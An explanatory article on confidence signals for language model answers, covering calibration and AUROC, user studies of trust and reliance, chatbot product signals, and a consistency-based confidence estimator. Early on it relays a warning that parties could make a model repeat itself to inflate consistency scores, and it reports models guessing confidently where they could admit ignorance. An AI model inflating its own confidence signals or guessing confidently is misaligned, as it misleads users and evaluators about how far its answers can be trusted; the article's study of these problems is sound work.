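# Misplaced trust in language model outputs and the gaming of confidence signals

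## What confidence signals are and when trust in them is misplaced

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, produce fluent text whether or not it is true, and readers often cannot tell from the prose alone. Developers and researchers therefore attach confidence signals to the answers. A confidence signal is anything shown with an answer that indicates how likely it is to be correct, such as a percentage, a coloured label or a hedge like "probably". A good signal helps people decide which answers to act on and which to check. Wrong answers seem more credible than they should when the signal is bad, and some people would profit from that.

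Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues at IBM (2024) raise this last possibility in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, which presents a procedure for predicting whether a model's answer is correct. They caution about adversaries who know what the procedure measures and try "to induce misplaced trust in LLMs they create or prefer". Suppose a company sells a chatbot and knows that an outside score rises whenever the chatbot gives the same answer five times in a row. The company could train the chatbot to repeat itself, and customers would see a higher score even though the answers were no more accurate. The words "or prefer" extend the warning beyond developers, since a reseller or a consultant with a favourite model could have the same motive.

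The warning is one sentence long, and the paper includes no experiment with such an attack. Pedapati and colleagues published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

A confidence estimator is a procedure that computes a confidence score for a model's answer. It computes the score from features, which are measured properties of the prompt, the answer or the model. Pedapati and colleagues mostly use consistency features. They give a model the same question several times, or in altered form, and measure how much the answers agree. Verbal confidence doesn't require an estimator because it appears in the model's own output, either as a number ("I am 80% sure") or in words ("I think").

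Gaming means changing the features in a way that raises the score without improving correctness. An adversary is a party that benefits when users trust outputs more than the outputs deserve, and that deliberately acts to bring this about. A developer who makes a model more consistent because customers dislike contradictory answers is therefore not an adversary, though the effect on the score may be the same.

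### Trust, reliance and misplaced trust

Trust is a belief about how likely a model is to be right, either in one answer or in general. Reliance is acting on an answer, for example by pasting a figure into a spreadsheet or filing a legal brief. A clerk facing a deadline may use a chatbot's answer despite distrusting it, and a doctor may trust the chatbot but still look up the dose because the hospital requires it. Asking people how much they trust a model is therefore a poor substitute for watching what they do with its answers. Overreliance is relying on a model more than its answers justify, most clearly when a user acts on a wrong answer that a reasonable check would have caught.

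Misplaced trust is trust that exceeds what accuracy warrants. Near-total trust can be sensible, as it is with a pocket calculator. But a user who thinks a chatbot is right nine times in ten, when it is right six times in ten, has misplaced trust even when a particular answer is correct. Detecting this error requires checking many answers and counting the correct ones, because a single answer doesn't show how often the chatbot is right.

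Users also need different evidence to trust a particular answer than to trust a model overall. A law firm partner choosing a chatbot needs to know how accurate its answers generally are, but a lawyer deciding whether to cite a particular case needs to know about that case. A model that is right 95% of the time may deserve a good deal of trust overall, but it will make about 50 errors in 1,000 answers, and users can't tell from the accuracy rate which answers are wrong.

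Pedapati and colleagues present their confidence estimates as a way to judge both single responses and the model as a whole, and suggest that the estimates could help people rank competing models. Their warning concerns trust in models, which makes sense commercially because an adversary would gain little by inflating the score on one answer but could move a product up a ranking by inflating the score on every answer.

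### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. If a system marks 100 answers "80%" and about 80 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, an evaluator sorts *N* answers into *M* groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

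$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(m) - \text{conf}(m)\bigr|$$

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m*, acc(*m*) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(*m*) is their average confidence. An ECE of 0 means average confidence equals accuracy in every group.

For example, a system might display 90% confidence on 100 answers and 60% confidence on another 100, with 60 correct answers in each group. The gap between accuracy and confidence is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30 in the first group and |0.60 − 0.60| = 0 in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

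The 0.15 is an average, and neither group of users sees a gap of that size. Users who see "60%" get an accurate number, while users who see "90%" get 40 errors per 100 answers when they expect 10. The formula also ignores the direction of the gap. If the 90% group had been labelled 30%, its gap would still be 0.30, but users would be too wary instead of too trusting. Coarse grouping can even hide such errors completely. If 100 answers are labelled 90%, another 100 are labelled 30%, and 60 in each batch are correct, pooling the batches gives an average confidence of 60%. That equals the accuracy, so the ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.

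Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A system can be well calibrated and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and its developer puts "60%" beside every answer. All the answers fall into one group whose confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so the ECE is 0, or close to 0 on fresh questions, where accuracy will vary a little. The AUROC is only 0.5, because every answer has the same confidence. The user learns how often the model is right overall, but not which answers are more likely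 to be right. Similarly, a weather forecaster who announced the yearly average chance of rain every morning would be well calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones.

The table compares four displays for a model that gets 120 of 200 answers right. Only the confidence signal changes.

| What the system displays | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on 100 answers (60 correct), 60% on 100 (60 correct) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
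| 60% on all 200 answers | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 100 answers (90 correct), 30% on 100 (30 correct) | 0 | 0.81 |
| 99% on the 120 correct answers, 95% on the 80 wrong ones | 0.39 | 1.00 |

A user should want the third display, because checking only the answers marked 30% means examining half the output and catching 70 of the 80 errors. The last display ranks the answers perfectly, so an engineer who knew how it assigned scores could filter out every error with a cut-off at 97%, but an ordinary reader would see "95%" beside a wrong answer and believe it. Either measure, reported alone, can make a system that misleads its users look better than it is, and Pedapati and colleagues report both for their estimator.

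### Signals in current products

Precise confidence percentages are common in research papers but hard to find in the best-known chatbots. OpenAI's and Google's help pages on accuracy and sources in ChatGPT and Gemini don't describe a numerical score beside an answer. In late 2026, users of the two products instead get the wording of the answer, links to sources, and general warnings.

OpenAI tells users in *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* that "Confidence isn't reliability" and that ChatGPT may express high confidence in incorrect answers. It recommends the search and deep research tools, which give answers with citations, and advises users to open the links and verify quotations and data themselves.

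Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* similarly says that only some responses come with links and a Sources button, which opens a panel of related material. In October 2024, Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps* described something closer to a graded signal, a button that checked statements from an answer using Google Search. A green highlight meant that the search had found content likely to be similar to the statement, and orange was the contrasting colour. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in a collection of design examples, describes the colours as a way of showing uncertainty visually. Google's current page on sources does not mention the button, but that alone does not establish that Google withdrew it.

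Green meant only that a statement resembled something on the web, though a hurried user might assume it meant more. A popular falsehood could therefore be marked green. Google also noted that the link beside a green statement was not necessarily what Gemini had used to write it. In general, a source link shows that a related page exists, and the reader still has to check whether the page supports the claim. People nevertheless treat links as evidence of reliability. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) reports that both confidence and source indicators influenced people's first impressions of an answer.

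In *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, Google acknowledges that Gemini can present inaccurate information as factual and says that it provides disclaimers within the product. A disclaimer that appears with every answer is like a confidence score that never changes. It is true of the model in general, but it cannot help a user tell wrong answers from right ones.

Readers have little else on the screen to judge by, so they rely heavily on an answer's hedges and caveats, and if they see no caveat they will reasonably conclude that none applies. Chatbots sometimes leave out caveats that do apply. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the responses to 22 of those questions. Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current,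 and several models stated rules that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all of it.

### How often leading models guess

The most direct confidence signal is a refusal to answer. When a model responds that it does not know, the user learns where its knowledge stops, which a guess would hide. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, measures how readily models guess with a test of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

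Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines its hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, which include wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The name is easy to misread. A rate of 50% means that on half of the questions the model failed to get right, it gave a wrong answer when it could have admitted ignorance, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

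The rate varies widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), with figures from 28 October 2026, reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were both at 50% at maximum effort. OpenAI's next release guessed more. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), dated 17 November, reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, also at maximum effort.

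A model with wide knowledge can still have a high guessing rate. Artificial Analysis reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, leads the test with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67. The net score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals, so the figures imply that the model answered about 12% of questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon got only 58% of questions correct in the October results, but its 11% guessing rate implies wrong answers on fewer than 5%.

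Excluding partial answers, about 93% of Carbon's answers on this test were right, compared with about 87% of Fable's. The questions are difficult, and these percentages will not carry over to everyday use. Fable is still the better choice for a buyer who wants the more knowledgeable model, but a user looking at a single unchecked answer has somewhat better reason to believe it if it came from Carbon.

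## How people respond to displayed confidence

A confidence signal can change how much people trust an answer, whether they act on it, and how good their decisions are. These three often do not change together. An adversary gains when trust and reliance rise, even if users' decisions do not improve and the users therefore gain nothing.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, notes that chat logs record what users type next but reveal little about their private beliefs or later choices. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a single label, though in simpler conditions than people normally encounter when using chatbots. Nearly all the evidence on confidence displays comes from such experiments.

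### How far a label moves trust

Augenstein and five co-authors published the largest of these experiments in October 2026. They showed 5,151 American adults, all regular users of generative AI, a screenshot of a phone conversation with a chatbot. Each person saw one question, either about snake plant care, a short physics problem, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, with a correct or a wrong answer. The wrong medical answer gave the starting dose of labetalol as 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct figure.

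Each group saw something different with the chatbot's answer. Some people saw a label for high or low confidence, others saw the same information in a more prominent bubble, and others saw it as a percentage (85% or 30%). Two groups saw icons for sources, and one of them also saw a sentence suggesting that experts agreed or that the sources were limited. A control group saw only the answer. Everyone rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated their trust again.

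Participants rated answers with a high-confidence signal 3.77 for accuracy, against 3.62 for answers with a low-confidence signal, a small difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. They also rated correct answers 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the signal, which the researchers had assigned at random, affected their judgement as much as whether the answer was right. The signal seemed to help wrong answers about as much as right ones, since the researchers found no significant difference in its effect on the two.

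Merely adding a confidence signal, high or low, made little difference to trust. Plain labels earned the highest trust ratings and percentages the lowest, but no format differed significantly from the bare answer. The low rating for percentages is surprising because most of the people the team interviewed beforehand said they preferred numbers. One possible reason is that "85%" makes a 15% chance of error explicit, while "high confidence" leaves it vague. One interviewee said he would want the number to be 100% for a question about his own health.

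People trusted the medical answers less than the others, whichever confidence signal they saw. The researchers also say that the signals seemed to work less well on medical questions. However, their tests of perceived accuracy show no significant interaction between topic and confidence level, so the evidence for that claim is weaker than the evidence that people trust medical answers less overall.

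The differences between formats disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Trust in the chatbot then depended overwhelmingly on correctness, differing by nearly two standard deviations between people who had seen a right answer and people who had seen a wrong one. This makes sense because people use confidence signals to judge whether an answer is right, and these participants already knew.

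Average trust fell more after the reveal among people who had seen a high-confidence signal (0.57 points) than among those who had seen a low-confidence one (0.41 points). Augenstein's team interprets the larger drop as a penalty for confident mistakes. Part of the difference may arise because trust that starts higher has further to fall to reach the same level. But the effect of the signal also varied with whether the answer was right, which suggests that some of the penalty is real.

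The researchers acknowledge that the experiment is limited because participants looked at one static screenshot and had nothing to decide. They were not going to take the labetalol, so they had little reason to study the label under the dose, which may partly explain the small effects.

### What people think "confidence" means

The interviews before the experiment involved only eight people, aged 16 to 29. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant, a problem that a larger sample of ratings would have hidden. Some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that."

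Suppose a well-calibrated display shows "85%". A user who takes this as a probability expects 15 errors in every 100 such answers and may look up the answers that matter, while a user who takes it as a sign that the answer was checked expects almost none. The second user's trust is misplaced even though nobody has tampered with anything, and better calibration would not fix this. Several interviewees switched between interpretations within the same conversation, so it would be a mistake to sort users into those who understand the number and those who don't.

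Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is. Augenstein's team also surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. For health questions, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer, and people more often searched online or opened the sources. Nearly 95% said they verified answers some of the time, but only 14 of the 1,000 said they always did.

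### Reliance on numbers

Displayed confidence seems to influence people more when they have a choice to make. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 online workers eight claims to fact-check. Each claim came with an AI system's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents that opened with a click. Participants could use the AI's prediction or choose to do more research. They used the prediction 62.6% of the time when the certainty was above 50%, and 46.5% when it was below.

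That is a difference of 16 percentage points, but relying on the AI's certainty did not help participants, because the researchers had chosen claims with as many wrong verdicts at high certainty as at low. Participants still used 73.4% of the correct predictions and only 35.7% of the incorrect ones, which they achieved by reading the evidence. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and participants named the evidence as a basis for 67.8% of their decisions, compared with 31% for the AI's certainty. Easy access to evidence reduced the influence of the AI's certainty but did not eliminate it.

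The exact size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. Each claim always appeared with the same level of certainty, and there were only two claims for each combination of certainty (high or low) and verdict (right or wrong). If the high-certainty claims also happened to have clearer evidence, that could explain some of the 16 points.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also reports that participants felt more confident in their own decisions when the AI displayed high certainty. This doctoral thesis reprints the experiment by Warren and colleagues, which Sun co-authored, so the finding is another result from the same 208 people and not a replication. It is still worrying, because if an AI's displayed certainty makes people surer of their own judgement, they have less reason to check it.

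Trust and reliance were related in this experiment, but loosely. People who reported more trust in the system followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.43, which means that trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in reliance. (The paper also gives negative correlations for each of the three groups of participants. These average −0.29, which is the overall correlation between trust and use of the evidence, so they probably belong to that comparison.)

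The way uncertainty is displayed also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares uncertainty shown for single tokens (words or parts of words), for relations within an answer, and for the answer as a whole. The token display made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at finding its errors. With the relation display, people clicked fewer links, made fewer web searches, and said they relied more on the AI, although they did not agree with it more often. They seem to have treated the uncertainty information as a replacement for checking, much like the interviewee who thought a confident chatbot had already verified its answer.

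### Reliance on words

Most chatbots express confidence in words, and languages differ in how much doubt a hedge conveys. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 English-French, 45 English-German and 45 English-Japanese bilinguals. Each participant saw hard geography questions in both their languages, with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. Since the answer itself never appeared, they could judge only by the phrasing and their own knowledge.

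Rathi and colleagues wanted to estimate how often people would end up relying on confident mistakes. They had separately asked three models thousands of exam questions and counted how many strongly worded answers were wrong. Multiplying that error rate by the rate at which people relied on strong wording gives what they call the overreliance risk:

$$\text{overreliance risk} = P(\text{person relies} \mid \text{strong wording}) \times P(\text{answer wrong} \mid \text{strong wording})$$

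The figures for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three models, were as follows.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

Misplaced trust is worst in Japanese, even though GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English. Hedges made up 59% of its expressions of confidence in Japanese. But hedging is more common in Japanese in general, and bilingual people were more willing to rely on a response with a hedged opening in Japanese than in English. A developer who tested a chatbot's hedges only on English speakers would overestimate how well they protect speakers of other languages.

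The risk figures are rough because they multiply reliance rates from geography trivia by error rates from academic exams. This also assumes that people are as likely to rely on a confident answer when it is wrong as when it is right, whereas a person who knows the subject will rely on wrong answers less often. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The finding about how people read hedges in different languages is more likely to remain true.

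### Whether decisions improve

A useful signal should make people accept more good advice and less bad advice. If it only makes them more cautious, they will reject both. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) reports an experiment designed around this distinction. In it, 400 people answered hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers deliberately supplied both good and bad advice, in equal amounts for the logic questions.

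One group saw plain advice, and a second saw advice that ended with a reminder to verify it. A third saw the argument for an answer but had to work out which answer it supported. For the fourth, the researchers highlighted uncertain words. A language model assigns a probability to each token as it writes, and tokens were coloured red if their probability was below about 37% and pink if it was between about 37% and 61%. These colours are easy to misread because a low probability can mean either that the model was unsure of a fact or that there were several equally good ways to phrase the sentence.

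The next table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from a participant's first answer. The last column shows the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice, calculated from unrounded figures. A ratio of 1 means that people followed good and bad advice equally often.

| What people saw | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Ratio |
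|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting cut reliance on bad advice by 18 percentage points, but reliance on good advice also fell by 14 points, which the experiment would have missed had it measured only overreliance. Neither the second drop nor the improvement in the ratio was statistically significant, so the safest reading is that highlighting made people warier without making them reliably better at telling good advice from bad. No group's accuracy on the logic questions differed significantly from that of the group given plain advice. Across the whole experiment, participants got 36% of answers correct alone and 46% with advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always sided with whoever was right, themselves or the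 AI.

People also disliked the highlighting, the only version that scored significantly lower than plain advice on all three final ratings, which covered the advice's accuracy, its helpfulness and whether it had made people more confident. On the logic questions, people in the highlighting group gained more confidence after deciding wrongly whether to follow the advice than after deciding correctly.

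Only the reminder to verify improved the ratio significantly. It was the same sentence every time, so it did not indicate which advice was bad, and any benefit must have come from participants' own scrutiny. The result is a weak basis for product design because it did not carry over to the bean jars and was the only significant improvement among a dozen comparisons of the ratio.

Highlighting lowered reliance in Bo and colleagues' study, whereas the token display in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* raised agreement with the AI. The tasks and designs differed, and neither result explains the other. Colouring a few doubtful words may make the unmarked words look reliable, in which case the effect would depend on how much of an answer is coloured. People did not become clearly better at telling good advice from bad in either study.

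Numerical confidence scores have a somewhat better record when they are informative. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) describes a preliminary study in which 181 people took a multiple-choice exam with help from Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model. Participants tended to use the confidence scores when the scores were reliable. The scores mainly helped the people who were doing worst and had less effect on average accuracy.

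Explanations can raise people's confidence without improving their decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of answers right alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, yet their confidence rose with the explanation. The sample was small, about 27 people judging from the reported test statistics. Participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so many of them would probably have done better by copying its answers than by trusting their own judgment.

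In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared a model's own confidence with people's confidence in its answers, and found that people overestimate a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises their experiments with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. Length therefore acts as an unintended confidence signal that competes with any score printed beside a long answer.

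An unreliable confidence score is not useful even to experts. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with 16 AI agents. On some questions, a team gave its own guess, saw guesses from two agents with confidence scores and explanations, then chose a final answer. Confidence scores guided only 2.2% of the decisions in which teams revised their guesses. Those decisions were right 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% for decisions based on the players' own knowledge.

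The scores failed partly because different people had built the agents, so 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. In one case, an agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, while its teammate gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87%. A buyer who used confidence estimates to compare models, as Pedapati and colleagues proposed, would have the same problem as the trivia teams if different developers had computed the scores in different ways.

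### Learning from feedback

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, ran early experiments on how people learn when to trust a model's wording. In the first, which gave no feedback, 25 people saw trivia questions with the openings of an AI's answers and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. They relied on strong openings like "I'm certain it's" about 90% of the time, and looked the answer up about 90% of the time when the opening was a hedge. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" as often as strong ones, because they took the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty.

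The researchers then turned the task into a game of 50 rounds, with 25 new players in each version. After every round, players found out whether they had chosen well. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. In the calibrated version, strong wording always came with correct answers and hedges with wrong ones. Players worked this out in about 20 rounds, after which they relied on 99% of the strongly worded answers and about 1% of the hedged ones.

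In the first 20 rounds of the overconfident version, five of the strongly worded answers were wrong. Players relied on 81% of the strongly worded answers, although only 66% were correct. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, but relying on a strongly worded answer earned a third of a point on average, and looking it up earned nothing. A player who could not tell which answers were wrong should therefore have relied on all of them. Players did accept many confident errors, and the same habit would be dangerous where an error does more harm than losing a point, such as in choosing a drug dose.

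In the last 30 rounds, the AI's confidence was calibrated again, but players who had begun with an overconfident AI still made the right choice only 86% of the time. Players who had begun with an underconfident AI, which hedged some correct answers, recovered to 98%. Early overconfidence therefore did more lasting harm than early underconfidence, at least within one session.

The harm probably came from players' slowness to regain trust rather than from continued misplaced trust. Players in the overconfident version relied on hedged answers 9% of the time. If about half the later answers were hedged, that would explain only four or five of the 14 wrong choices in every 100, and the rest must have come from players who looked up strongly worded answers that were now correct. These players had learned that confident wording could be wrong and were slow to believe it again. The groups were small,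 and the researchers had excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, so ordinary users may learn more slowly than these figures suggest.

Gor and colleagues' trivia players also improved with practice. When the two agents disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% later. They could also mute an agent that kept answering badly, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by doing so. The players were skilled and motivated, and they saw the agents' mistakes within minutes, but 73% of their muting decisions still came later than ideal, often after the agent had already lost the team points.

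The evidence for learning and the evidence for lasting harm are compatible. People learn a signal's meaning quickly when it stays the same and they soon find out who was right. When the meaning changes, what they learned earlier makes it harder to adjust, even if the change is for the better. Both findings depend on feedback that chatbot users seldom get. A student who never discovers that a chatbot supplied a wrong date for an essay has no reason to doubt the signal that came with it.

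Even errors that people notice have mixed effects on trust. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible answers. Of those who used language models, 49% said these errors had not changed their trust, 20% reported a slight loss and 31% a significant one. Unchanged trust need not be naive, since some people had been sceptical from the start and others trusted a chatbot only where mistakes didn't matter. A few seem to have lost trust during the survey itself, when the researchers showed them an example. The survey also found that 14% were unsure whether they had ever met a false answer.

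## How a confidence estimator turns features into a score

In many of these experiments, the researchers chose the labels and percentages themselves, so they could pair a high score with a wrong answer. A confidence estimator in a real product has to compute its score before anyone knows whether the answer is right. Pedapati and colleagues' estimator does this with black-box access, meaning it receives only the text a model returns. It can therefore score a commercial chatbot whose developer reveals nothing about its internals.

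A model should give the same answer to a repeated or slightly reworded question if it has learned that answer, and varying answers if it hasn't. The estimator repeats and rewords the question, measures how much the answers vary, and converts the measurements into a probability that the original answer is correct.

### Six ways to make answers vary

Pedapati and colleagues use six techniques. Four of them alter the prompt by changing the accompanying passage or, if there is none, the question.

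- Resampling leaves the prompt alone and collects five answers. Two come from methods that look for the most probable wording, and three come from random draws among the likely tokens.
- Paraphrasing uses translation software to turn the text into French and back into English.
- Sentence reordering shuffles up to five sentences that contain names, such as those of people or places.
- Repetition picks one of those sentences and repeats it three times.
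- Stopword removal deletes common words such as "the" and "are" but keeps negatives, because deleting "not" would reverse the meaning.
- Splitting the response leaves the prompt alone and cuts a longer answer into two parts, to see whether they contradict each other.

The altered prompts are useful only if they still mean the same thing as the originals. The researchers checked this on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, using an inference model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. More than 99% of the altered prompts followed from the originals. But the researchers didn't check whether the originals followed from the altered prompts, so a passage that had lost an important detail could still have passed.

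### From answers to features

For every technique except splitting, the estimator collects five answers and computes two features. The first is the number of distinct meanings. Two answers have the same meaning if each follows from the other, so "excellent", "great" and "bad" count as two meanings. The second is the average word overlap between pairs of answers, which the researchers measure from 0 to 1 with the standard tool ROUGE.

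The count of meanings and word overlap make up for each other's weaknesses. The count of meanings should treat "Britain" and "the United Kingdom" as the same answer, even though they share no words. Word overlap gives a finer measure when answers differ only in part, and it does not depend on the inference model.

Splitting the response adds an eleventh and final feature, the highest probability that any two parts of the answer contradict each other. This feature seems to have contributed little. Most of the question-answering prompts asked for answers of fewer than five words, which are too short to split, and the feature was not among the four most important in any test, even on summaries.

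The full procedure needs about 25 answers to score one, but collecting three per technique instead of five lowered AUROC by at most 0.03.

### Labels and logistic regression

To learn how the features relate to correctness, the estimator needs questions with known answers. Pedapati and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each dataset. They labelled the model's answer correct if its ROUGE score against the reference answer was above 0.3.

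This is a crude test. If the reference answer is "William Shakespeare", then "William Marlowe" matches one of the two words, so it scores 0.5 and counts as correct. "The Bard of Avon" scores 0 and counts as wrong. The researchers acknowledge that ROUGE makes mistakes, and they got similar results on summaries with GPT-4 as the judge. But because the estimator learns to predict these labels, its scores are only as reliable a guide to the truth as the labels are.

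Logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict the labels from the features:

$$\text{confidence} = \sigma(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{11}x_{11}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Each *x* is the value of a feature, each *w* is its weight, and *b* is a constant. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. After training, the weights stay fixed and the estimator applies them to new questions, for which it has no reference answers.

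A smaller version with two features and invented coefficients shows the arithmetic:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(4s - k)$$

Here *s* is the average similarity of the answers and *k* is the number of distinct meanings. Suppose someone asks a chatbot five times when a bridge opened, and it answers March 1921, March 1921, May 1921, May 1921 and June 1920. There are three different dates, so *k* = 3. Five answers make ten pairs. Two pairs match completely, four share one word out of two, and four share nothing, so *s* = (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 4 × 0) / 10 = 0.4. The score is

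$$\sigma(4 \times 0.4 - 3) = \sigma(-1.4) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1.4}} \approx 0.20$$

If this estimator were well calibrated, about one in five answers with that score would be right. The low score is reasonable because at most two of the five dates can be correct.

### How well it worked

Pedapati and colleagues tested the full estimator on four question-answering datasets and two sets of news articles to summarise. The table shows some of their results alongside those of the best of seven earlier methods.

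| Dataset and model | AUROC | Best earlier method's AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia), GPT-4 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Natural Questions (web searches), GPT-4 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| CoQA (conversations about a passage), Llama 2 13B | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage), Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| XSUM (summaries), Pegasus | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| CNN Daily Mail (summaries), BART | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.19 |

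The estimator had the highest AUROC in all 16 question-answering tests, and its expected calibration error there never exceeded 0.06. It was much weaker on summaries, where a text can be partly right. For BART's summaries, it did little better than chance and slightly worse than word overlap alone.

The comparison favours the new estimator somewhat, because it was trained on labelled answers from the same dataset, while most of the earlier methods apply a fixed formula. It did not need many labels, though, since cutting the training examples from 1,000 to 250 lowered AUROC on the question-answering datasets by at most 0.07. It also kept its lead when the earlier methods could use the same number of answers, so collecting more answers does not fully explain its advantage.

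All of these models are old. GPT-4, the strongest, dates from 2023, and BART and Pegasus date from 2019. None has the reasoning mode, common in current models, that writes out a long chain of working before answering. The results show that the method can work, but not how accurate it would be on a chatbot released in 2026.

Word overlap ranked as the most important feature in nearly every test. On TriviaQA and CoQA, overlap between resampled answers came first for all four models. On SQuAD, overlap after sentence reordering came first for all four, and for Flan-UL2 no other feature had a weight large enough to report. The score can therefore depend almost entirely on one of its 11 possible inputs. The ranking is approximate because the researchers ordered features by the size of their weights, which depends partly on each feature's scale.

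Because the same features mattered for different models, Pedapati and colleagues tried training the estimator on one model's answers and using it on another's. An estimator trained on Llama 2 had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.94 on GPT-4's answers, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.91 to 0.96 for estimators trained on GPT-4. The largest drop in AUROC on question answering was 0.08. The researchers suggest that a single estimator could serve many models, which would avoid the need to collect and label answers from each new one.

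They tested this only within datasets, and expect moving an estimator from one dataset to another to be harder. They also report only ranking measures for the transferred estimators, not ECE, so the scores could be far too high even where the ranking is good. Inflated scores would mislead a buyer who compared models by their average scores.

### Other kinds of estimator

Estimators that use token probabilities need only one answer, but the developer has to disclose the probability that the model assigned to each token. Some estimators average these probabilities over the answer. Others use token entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. With a related method, P(True), the estimator shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true or false. The score is the probability that the model gives to "True".

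In *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026) tested token entropy and P(True) on Mistral 7B. On TriviaQA, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.65 and P(True) had 0.70. Token entropy does poorly partly because it reflects uncertainty about phrasing as well as about facts, as the highlighting in Bo and colleagues' experiment did.

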